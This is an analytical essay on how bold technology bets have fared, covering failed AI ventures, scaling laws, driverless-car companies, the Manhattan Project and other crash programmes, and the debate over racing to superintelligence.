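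Golder and Tellis's list includes many similar cases. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. MITS sold a personal computer six years before IBM, and the Magnavox Odyssey games console came out 12 years before Nintendo's. In each case a later firm came to lead the market. An observer who dismissed the product because the pioneer declined would have missed a large industry.

These stories may comfort a founder whose company is failing, since they suggest the idea was merely early, but they too are a selected sample. Golder and Tellis studied only products that eventually became established, so every faded pioneer on their list had an idea that someone later made work. The list cannot show how many failed companies were early and how many were wrong. To find out, a researcher would have to start with all the companies that closed in a given year and check, decades later, whether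 anyone had succeeded with the same idea. The same check would be useful for AI companies that closed.

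## How have bold bets in AI turned out?

AI has a long record of expensive failures, many of which left something useful behind. The table lists five of them and one bet that is still running. The five were chosen because they fell short, so they can't be used to estimate how often bold bets fail.

| Bet | Goal | Money | Result | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason by logic | $417 million spent | Working machines, few commercial uses | Trained engineers, free software |
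| Strategic Computing, US, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence | $1 billion spent | Goal abandoned | Speech recognition, planning software, research vehicles |
| Cyc, US, since 1984 | Common sense, typed in by hand | $200 million spent | No general intelligence | A small company with paying customers |
| Inflection, 2022–2024 | A personal AI for everyone | $1.5 billion raised | Microsoft hired most of the staff | A business software company |
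| Adept, 2022–2024 | AI that can operate any software | $415 million raised | Amazon hired most of the staff | A team and a licence at Amazon |
| Meta's Reality Labs, since late 2020 | The metaverse, a shared virtual world | $92 billion lost | Unfinished | Smart glasses |

### Three attempts to build reasoning machines

Japan's trade ministry hoped the Fifth Generation project would produce computers that reason from stored knowledge, and would prove that Japan could do original research. The engineers used logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

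Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, concluded that the project reached its technological goals. Its supporters had also hoped that within ten years it would prove logic programming superior and get commercial products well under way, but neither happened. Shapiro partly blamed the artificial setting, in which people wrote applications they didn't need themselves. A *New York Times* report reproduced by San José State University credits the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

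Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped to sell a billion-dollar American programme. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together and then combine them into machines that could see, hear, speak and think. Many in Congress saw this as the answer to Japan. Even some supporters of the programme later observed that the Japanese had been on the wrong track before the Americans started, so an overrated threat had helped to justify the programme.

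DARPA's initiative never combined its parts into a working whole. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their 1983 goals, but computer vision did not, and DARPA cancelled its self-driving land vehicle. Some people say DART, a program for planning military transport, helped the 1991 Gulf War effort enough to justify everything the initiative spent on AI. If they are right, the initiative was worth the money even though it failed at its stated goal.

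DARPA never announced the failure. It redirected the work towards faster computers for scientific problems while funding continued under the old budget heading, and Congress did not ask for an accounting. The agency had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a new director withdrew the funding because praise would look like a whitewash and criticism would help the agency's enemies. The historians got more and better documents from former employees' garages, attics and basements than from DARPA itself. They suggest that DARPA fails in perhaps 85 percent of its attempts, though this is a rough guess.

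Timing may explain the results as much as boldness does. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. Machines now do much of what DARPA wanted, using methods and computers that nobody had in 1983.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people enter millions of facts and rules. He predicted that once Cyc had enough of them, it would start learning by reading and running its own experiments. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Tsai (2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's conclusion that this never happened, despite 30 million entries and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat repeatedly said the breakthrough was close.

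The company behind Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes projects in health care and finance. In one, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is kinder than Liu. He acknowledges that many people write Cyc off but credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make this kind of AI work.

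### Companies that disappeared into larger ones

Recent failures can be harder to recognise. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who co-wrote the case for blitzscaling. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users, far fewer than ChatGPT. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's models. The rest of the company turned to business customers.

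Adept wanted to build both general intelligence and a product that could operate software for office workers. In June 2024 it said that doing both would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and most of the staff, and licensed the company's technology.

Both companies failed as independent AI developers, but a researcher who counted only closures would miss them, and one who counted deals might record them as successes. Their founders moved into senior jobs, and investors reportedly got back roughly their money or a little more. The people who took the risk were much better protected than the typical founder in Hall and Woodward's data, probably because larger companies badly wanted their skills.

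### Meta's metaverse

Meta changed its name from Facebook in 2021 to signal a bet on the metaverse. Its Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026). *Reality Labs Lost $4.62 Billion in Q2* (Whitfield, 2026) put the division's total losses from late 2020 through the end of June at roughly $88 billion. The third-quarter loss brings that to about $92 billion, more than 200 times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation, not adjusted for inflation.

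Meta has scaled back its original vision. In March 2026 it decided to remove Horizon Worlds, its virtual social world, from its headsets, then partly reversed the decision days later. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that by November the company was removing the Worlds feed from its phone app for some users. Zuckerberg says Meta will release new VR devices only when it has major breakthroughs.

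But some of the $92 billion could still pay off through AI glasses and other wearable hardware, which now get 70 percent of the division's spending, according to Outlook Respawn. Meta expects the division's annual loss to fall from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, according to a Chinese summary of its results, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

Meta can afford to wait because its social networks and other apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the same quarter, four times the Reality Labs loss. A startup with the same idea and sales would have closed years ago. Meta's losses remain visible because the company is still operating and has to publish them every three months.

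### The bet on scaling

Ilya Sutskever made the case for scaling up AI in a July 2017 email to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, which OpenAI (2024) published. He argued that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, had been the right approach all along but needed modern hardware to work. He thought developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of hardware.

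He also wrote that within three years, robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. He expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of the following month.

Nearly all of this came later than Sutskever predicted. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that AI had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Nobody has completely solved robotics or adversarial examples. As for hardware, Meta alone put $34.9 billion into capital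 investments in the third quarter of 2026. Sutskever was right about the direction of progress but badly wrong about how long it would take and how much it would cost, so a backer who needed results by 2020 could have lost everything.

By then, OpenAI had measured its bot for the video game Dota 2 playing better with more computing power and improving with every extra day of training. The rest of Sutskever's case was historical. He suggested that slow computers might explain all of AI's past failures. This explanation at least took the failures into account, but it could excuse almost any failed AI project, and nobody could test it without building the faster computers.

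Better evidence arrived as the sums grew. The 2017 plan called for up to $12 million of equipment. In December of that year Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, published measurements showing that errors fell predictably as training data increased. Microsoft made its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2020 an OpenAI team published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, follows a simple curve:

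loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the computing power used in training, divided sensibly between a bigger model and more data. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power, because 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20. The returns were poor but steady. Andrews (2026) notes in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* that the pattern held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

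Andrews calls this "mathematical proof that scaling worked", which is too strong. The researchers had fitted a curve to past results, and it could have flattened out. The curve also tracked text prediction, so anyone who expected better prediction to produce a capable programmer or mathematician was still relying on an untested assumption. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of data they used. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion adjustable values, beat OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, after training on far more text. The labs could correct that mistake within a couple of years because they kept measuring their results.

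Well-informed people had doubted the bet. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalled Bill Gates telling him that he would "burn this billion dollars". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, admitted in 2019 that he had been highly dismissive of such work. Sutskever himself had written in February 2016 that large clusters of computers mattered less than powerful ideas. Musk's objection was mainly about money, and in December 2018 he told OpenAI to raise billions a year immediately or forget it. People retell Gates's remark because he was wrong. Warnings about projects that did fail make duller stories, so the best-known sceptics are a biased sample too.

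By late 2026 the technical bet had clearly succeeded, although the labs had changed their approach. In 2024, amid reports that making models bigger was, on its own, bringing smaller gains, they began using more computing power to let models reason before answering. It is not yet clear whether the financial bet will pay off. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending was about $2 billion more than the $32.8 billion in cash its operations brought in.

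This success is much stronger evidence for the value of measurement than for the value of boldness. Lenat had no curve showing that Cyc was getting closer to learning for itself, and its developers never tested it on public benchmarks. Suppose that 4 of 20 large bets are based on measured trends and have a 50 percent chance of success, while the other 16 have a 5 percent chance. On average, 2.8 of the 20 bets will succeed, or 14 percent, and 2 of those successes will come from the 4 bets based on measured trends. Someone who sees the 14 percent success rate and makes a large bet without any measurements has only a 5 percent chance of success.

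### What OpenAI tried and dropped

In June 2017, Sutskever sent Musk an update with headings for computing power, Dota 2, learning new games, robotics and self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other. He called self-play "a key path to AGI". No heading was for language models, which later made OpenAI famous.

OpenAI's Dota bot beat the world champions in April 2019, and OpenAI then retired it. PPO, the bot's learning method, later helped to train ChatGPT. Sutskever had expected a robot hand to master a Rubik's cube or a similar trick within six months. It solved a cube in October 2019, and by 2021 OpenAI had disbanded the robotics team, though it began hiring roboticists again a few years later. OpenAI had placed several bets and moved its money to the one that was working, behaving more like an investor than a founder who stakes everything on one idea.

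Later histories often leave out this detail. Andrews presents the people who left Google after inventing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as having bet their careers on its promise. He mentions Adept only in parentheses, as a company that two of them had left to start another. When OpenAI published its 2017 emails, it described itself in the introduction as the leading AI research lab and recalled that Musk had told it that it would fail. The frontier labs that now tell the field's history are the ones that survived, and a lab that had taken Musk's advice to "forget it" would have had little reason to publish a timeline.

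### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars seem to offer a cleaner test, because several companies pursued the same goal at different speeds. The technology has roots in Strategic Computing, which paid for self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from the university's robotics centre.

Uber moved fast on self-driving cars. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that its test cars were struggling to go 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo, Google's sister company, averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. That month an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a street in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly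 because Uber had not designed it to expect people outside crossings. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, and the remaining operator was looking at her phone. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to a startup, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company.

American drivers kill roughly one person every 80 million miles. Uber's self-driving cars had driven two or three million miles when one of them killed someone. At the ordinary rate, the chance of a death by that point was about 3 percent. One death is too few to measure the risk precisely, but together with the investigators' findings it suggests that the cars were much more dangerous than ordinary traffic.

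Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, was running hundreds of driverless cars by 2023 and planned to enter many more cities. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the technology into driver assistance.

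Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This evidence is strong for injuries but weaker for deaths, because ordinary drivers would kill only three or four people over that distance.

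Waymo has had setbacks too. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix.

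Three companies are too few to show that caution wins. Suppose a cautious company has a 60 percent chance of surviving and a bold one has a 30 percent chance. The chance that the cautious company survives while two bold ones fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29 percent. If caution makes no difference and every company has a 40 percent chance, the same result still occurs 14 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6). The result is only about twice as likely if caution helps, and even that overstates the evidence if people picked the three companies because they knew how each had turned out.

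The companies differed in more than speed. Waymo started years earlier and had a parent that could fund it through a decade with almost no revenue. Cruise might have survived its accident if it had been open with regulators, so its closure is partly evidence about honesty rather than speed. Argo AI was cautious and had billions of dollars from Ford and Volkswagen, but it closed in October 2022, without a comparable accident, after its backers decided profits were too far away.

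California had licensed more than 60 companies to test self-driving cars by 2020. A researcher could rate each one's pace and safety practices from records made at the time, then compare how many of the fast and slow companies lasted and how many people their cars hurt.

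## What does the Manhattan Project show about crash programmes?

Uber, Cruise and Waymo risked their investors' money on driverless cars, but in a Manhattan Project for AI, a government would take the risk. The original Manhattan Project is the best-known crash programme, a large, state-funded effort to reach one technical goal quickly. It produced working atomic bombs within three years of its formal start in August 1942. People who cite it rarely mention the crash programmes that failed. They also tend to leave out that the project's leaders carried on after learning in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

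### Factories, money and secrecy

The Manhattan Project was mostly a construction job, although popular accounts centre on the physicists at Los Alamos. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put the cost of Los Alamos at about $74 million by the end of 1945, less than 4 percent of the roughly $2 billion total. About $1.2 billion went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and $390 million to Hanford in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium. The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. Hanford's contractor, DuPont, hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500, because so many quit. Oak Ridge used close to 1 percent of US electricity generation. A plan like Altman's in 2015, to attract the top 50 or so people in a field, copies Los Alamos, the least expensive of the three sites.

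*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report by the policy analyst Deborah Stine, puts the Manhattan Project's original cost estimate at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. It survived partly because hardly anyone in Congress knew about it. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque. If the project had been public and the country at peace, Congress might well have cancelled it before it produced anything.

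### Why it worked

The common explanation that the project succeeded because the physics was already known is about half true. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. They seriously underestimated how much uranium it would need, but they got the essential physics right, so governments had something definite to decide on.

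When the Manhattan Project began, nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb. Los Alamos first planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors gives off stray neutrons, which would set off such a bomb too early. They had to switch to implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives that all go off within about a millionth of a second. Gillier and Lenfle found in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that the people running the implosion experiments lacked theory, adequate instruments and an established organisation.

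A clear goal helped too, because success was easy to judge. A single test in the desert in July 1945 showed that implosion worked. The government was the only customer, so the bomb never had to compete on price.

The project paid for several routes to bomb material at once. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and its mass differs from that of the common uranium-238 by little more than 1 percent, which makes the two very hard to separate. Engineers considered four methods: electromagnets, gas pumped through fine membranes, heat, and centrifuges. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, dropped centrifuges in late 1943 and built huge plants for the other three. Plutonium, made at Hanford, was a fifth route. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, treats the project as a case of hedging against problems that nobody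 can predict.

Some invented numbers show why hedging helps. If each of five routes has a 30 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

But if all five also rest on a shared assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true, the figure falls to about 42 percent. Several AI labs that train similar models in similar ways are closer to this second case, because an error in their common approach to safety would affect all of them.

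Nobody in 1942 could have picked the right way to make bomb material, although hedging looks wasteful in hindsight. Oak Ridge cost three times as much as Hanford, yet by the end of 1945 it had made enough uranium for only three or four bombs, while Hanford could supply plutonium for a new one about every ten days. Centrifuges, which Groves dropped, are now the cheapest way to enrich uranium, but only after decades of work on materials.

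### Apollo and the programmes people seldom cite

The other famous success is Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon six times. Stine compared Apollo and the Manhattan Project with American research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo, an effort that people generally regard as less successful.

| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Average per year | Share of GDP in peak year |
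|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 only | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.1% |

In its best-funded years, energy research got as much money annually as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project, although this was a much smaller share of the economy. Stine considers the differences in goals and customers more important. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal, and their customer was the government. Energy researchers had to produce technologies that were clean, varied and cheap enough for private companies to buy, and those aims sometimes conflicted.

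In 2009 members of the House of Representatives proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". Its seven goals included a working fusion reactor and a way to make radioactive waste safe for 5,000 years. The House voted it down 256 to 172.

Other large efforts come up much less often:

| Programme | Aim | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 rocket, Germany, 1942–1945 | Bombard distant cities | 2 billion marks | Thousands of rockets, no change in the war's outcome |
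| Nuclear-powered aircraft, US, 1946–1961 | A bomber that could stay up for days | About $1 billion | No nuclear-powered flight |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, US, 1980–1986 | Replace imported oil with fuel from coal and shale | About $20 billion on offer, mostly unspent | A few plants, then closure |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, US, 1983–1993 | A shield against nuclear missiles | About $30 billion | No shield |

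As with the failed AI bets, we can't calculate a success rate from these four cases, but we can use them to test explanations. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation fits Stine's account well, because the reason for the programme depended on the price of oil and disappeared when the price fell.

The US programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft failed even though reactors already worked, the goal was easy to test, the military was the customer, and the government paid two companies to develop rival engines. A reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the crew, and a heavy aircraft flies badly. Long-range missiles were also making the bomber less necessary, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. The usual conditions for a successful crash programme therefore aren't enough. The task also has to be physically practical, and engineers may not find out whether it is until they have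 spent most of the money.

The V-2 shows that a programme can reach its technical goal and still fail at its purpose. By the end of the war, Germany was making more than 600 rockets a month, but they were very inaccurate. About 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers worked on them, and a third of those workers died.

Counting wartime atomic research in Germany or Japan as a failed Manhattan Project would inflate the list of failures. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium project was assigned to study nuclear energy and had a budget of about 10 million marks, one two-hundredth of what the V-2 cost. In Japan, physicists in Tokyo tried to enrich uranium on a small scale until an air raid destroyed their building in April 1945. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, notes that US officials had discounted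 Japan because it lacked uranium, industrial capacity and enough atomic physicists.

### The race against Germany

The US launched its project because it feared a German bomb, and that fear was reasonable. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. According to HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research well before the US. It also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. Popp and colleagues think that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940.

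The German army did not follow up. In February 1942 it compiled a report that praised plutonium as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret papers, contained no work on plutonium. Nobody in Germany had written anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The historian Mark Walker is more generous to the scientists and thinks they did as much as they could with the materials they had. He and Popp's team agree that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb would have needed.

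Some Allied scientists suspected as much. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program, no large-scale project", because too many leading physicists were publishing on other subjects. In March 1944 Oppenheimer told a security officer about a German paper that, taken at face value, suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deliberate deception. A worried government can dismiss almost any reassuring evidence this way, and according to Houghton, American officials continued to believe until 1944 that Germany was significantly ahead.

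Better evidence came from the Alsos Mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team reached Strasbourg and found the papers of German physicists. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind on reactors.

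### Rotblat leaves and the work goes on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was giving the sense of the remark from memory, four decades later. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had no bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying, which he refuted, and told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

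In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the Germans were no longer competing to build a bomb. Rotblat learned from conversations at the time and later why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought the majority were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

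Japan was a serious reason to continue the project, not an excuse invented afterwards, but it was different from the reason the project began. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project had cost so much and grown so complex that stopping was out of the question. Fear of Germany had created an organisation of more than 100,000 people, and its continuation no longer depended on that fear.

### How much a rival's progress can justify

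A critic who cites only the German case to argue that rivals are always weaker than they look is also selecting cases. Soon afterwards, American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union. Its consensus was that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but they tested one in 1949.

The Manhattan Project helped to produce that second rival. Soviet spies passed on its secrets, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design used on Nagasaki. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and other teams would stay close behind, so a leading AI lab should not count on having time for safety work at the end. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports his conclusion in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

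A racer also has to allow for the possibility that there is no race. In the earlier invented example, a careful lab with a 10 percent risk of causing disaster removed 5 percentage points of risk by entering a race against a reckless rival. If the extra hurry adds 2, the net gain is 3 points. But if the rival isn't trying, the careful lab creates a 10-point risk that would not otherwise exist. With g as the probability that the rival is real, and leaving aside any benefits of the technology, entering reduces the risk only if

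3 × g > 10 × (1 − g)

which means that g must be above about 77 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the rival should enter, and should stop if new evidence brings that down to 50. The sum is easy enough to redo, but in late 1944 Rotblat was almost alone in acting on the new answer.

For AI the supposed rival is usually China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that US-associated actors, many of them in the technology industry, have built and promoted nearly all of the story that it is. They also note that the US has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. This is good evidence about what China says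 and does in public, but the Soviet bomb shows that a state can work hard on something without saying so. Rendall and colleagues also accept that China may start racing if it comes to believe that America already is.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The following month *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the case for such a race defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. A technology that could overpower any army would also endanger the country that built it if people lost control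 of it. Whoever commanded it would also have enough power at home to end democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Suppose each gets 4 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country then does best by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, and by racing only if it expects its rival to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Mutual inspections could therefore be enough to keep a trust dilemma from becoming a race.

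Their argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can still want to be ahead. The argument also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could, but many of the researchers Hatz reviewed worry that software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

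Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject the commission's plan on practical grounds. They picture a desert compound full of chips and researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. Satellites could easily spot it, and China would be more likely to sabotage it than to wait for American dominance. They still model their own proposal on nuclear deterrence, with each country holding back because the others could wreck its AI projects. They also write that several companies are already running "AI Manhattan Projects". Rendall and colleagues find the threat of attack less convincing, because they find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing.

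The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a more appealing case for racing, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes its government would want to. The Manhattan Project offers some support for their reply. When Germany dropped out of the race, the project had an enormous lead, and nobody used it to slow down. The US did try to use its lead in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one analysis in Hatz's review, it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

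In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools built on federal data and supercomputers. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But it also required the department to list at least 20 scientific challenges, which by Stine's criteria makes the mission much more like energy research than like the Manhattan Project.

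In *Against the Manhattan Project Framing of AI Alignment*, the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung criticise the idea that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is a technical puzzle that a big enough team could solve once and for all. They argue that alignment comes in degrees, is partly a social problem and has no agreed test. If they are right, a safety project could not have an equivalent of the 1945 desert test, which showed that the bomb worked.

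### The best case for the analogy

Historians cannot rerun the 1940s without the Manhattan Project, and Hatz notes that researchers also worry about learning from a single case. If someone starts by treating every success rate for crash programmes as equally likely and then sees one programme succeed, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is between 16 and 99 percent. Even this wide range is valid only if they would also have chosen the case had it failed.

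Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. She finds that researchers mostly use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to resemble a bomb. They draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, warnings about plans that failed, and examples of radical proposals that governments once took seriously. None of these uses depends on how often crash programmes work.

Supporters of an AI Manhattan Project can go further and treat it as insurance. In 1942 the bomb might easily have failed, but it would have been a catastrophe if only Germany had atomic weapons, and the US could guard against that risk for 0.4 percent of its economic output in the most expensive year. On this view, the decision would have been just as sound if the bombs had never worked. Likewise, if a hostile government has a real chance of getting decisive AI first, a public project could be worth its cost even with poor odds of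 success, so a list of cancelled aircraft and fuel plants doesn't rebut the argument.

But a crash programme meant as insurance should not make the disaster more likely. The American project could not provoke Germany into racing, because German intelligence apparently had no idea how big it was, even though it employed 125,000 people. China would know about an AI Manhattan Project from the day Congress voted for it, and could start racing in response.

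## If past fears did not come true, were the risks small?

The physicists who planned the first atomic test had to consider whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. It didn't. Another argument for pressing ahead with AI relies on past fears that, like this one, did not come true. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that every transformative advance made people afraid of being left behind, but that "each time humanity has come out with more people sharing greater prosperity", and he expects the same of AI.

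Others had made broader versions of the argument. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that every important new technology has set off a moral panic. Later that month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a public debate in Toronto that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and that some people believed train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

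Zuckerberg is discussing only whether people will be left behind, and his answer is about the prosperity of humanity as a whole. The handloom weavers who lost their living to power looms did not end up better off, although average living standards eventually rose. Neither fact is much evidence about whether a technology could kill a large share of humanity.

### Warnings that came true

Lists like LeCun's contain only technologies that turned out to be safe enough to keep, and they leave out warnings that came true. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria.

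The argument works only if people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies. LeCun's examples show only that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe, which is close to true by definition. Applying that claim to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe too, and that is the point in dispute. Someone could use an equally selective list of airships, asbestos and leaded petrol to argue that AI is dangerous.

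Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad results and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. His main reason for dismissing an AI catastrophe is that AI is a machine, with no more desire to kill people than a toaster has. That claim may be wrong, but it does not depend on the history he cites.

A better argument from history is that people made dangerous technologies safe by repairing them after they failed. Early engines caught fire, and engineers responded with better fuel lines, firewalls and extinguishers. This is a real pattern, but it depends on early failures being small enough to learn from. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a reply to Zuckerberg, the columnist Casey Newton complains that the essay never explains how to handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. (Newton discloses that his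 fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.)

On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is little money in it. He admits that there are few precedents, asks for humility, and says he would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

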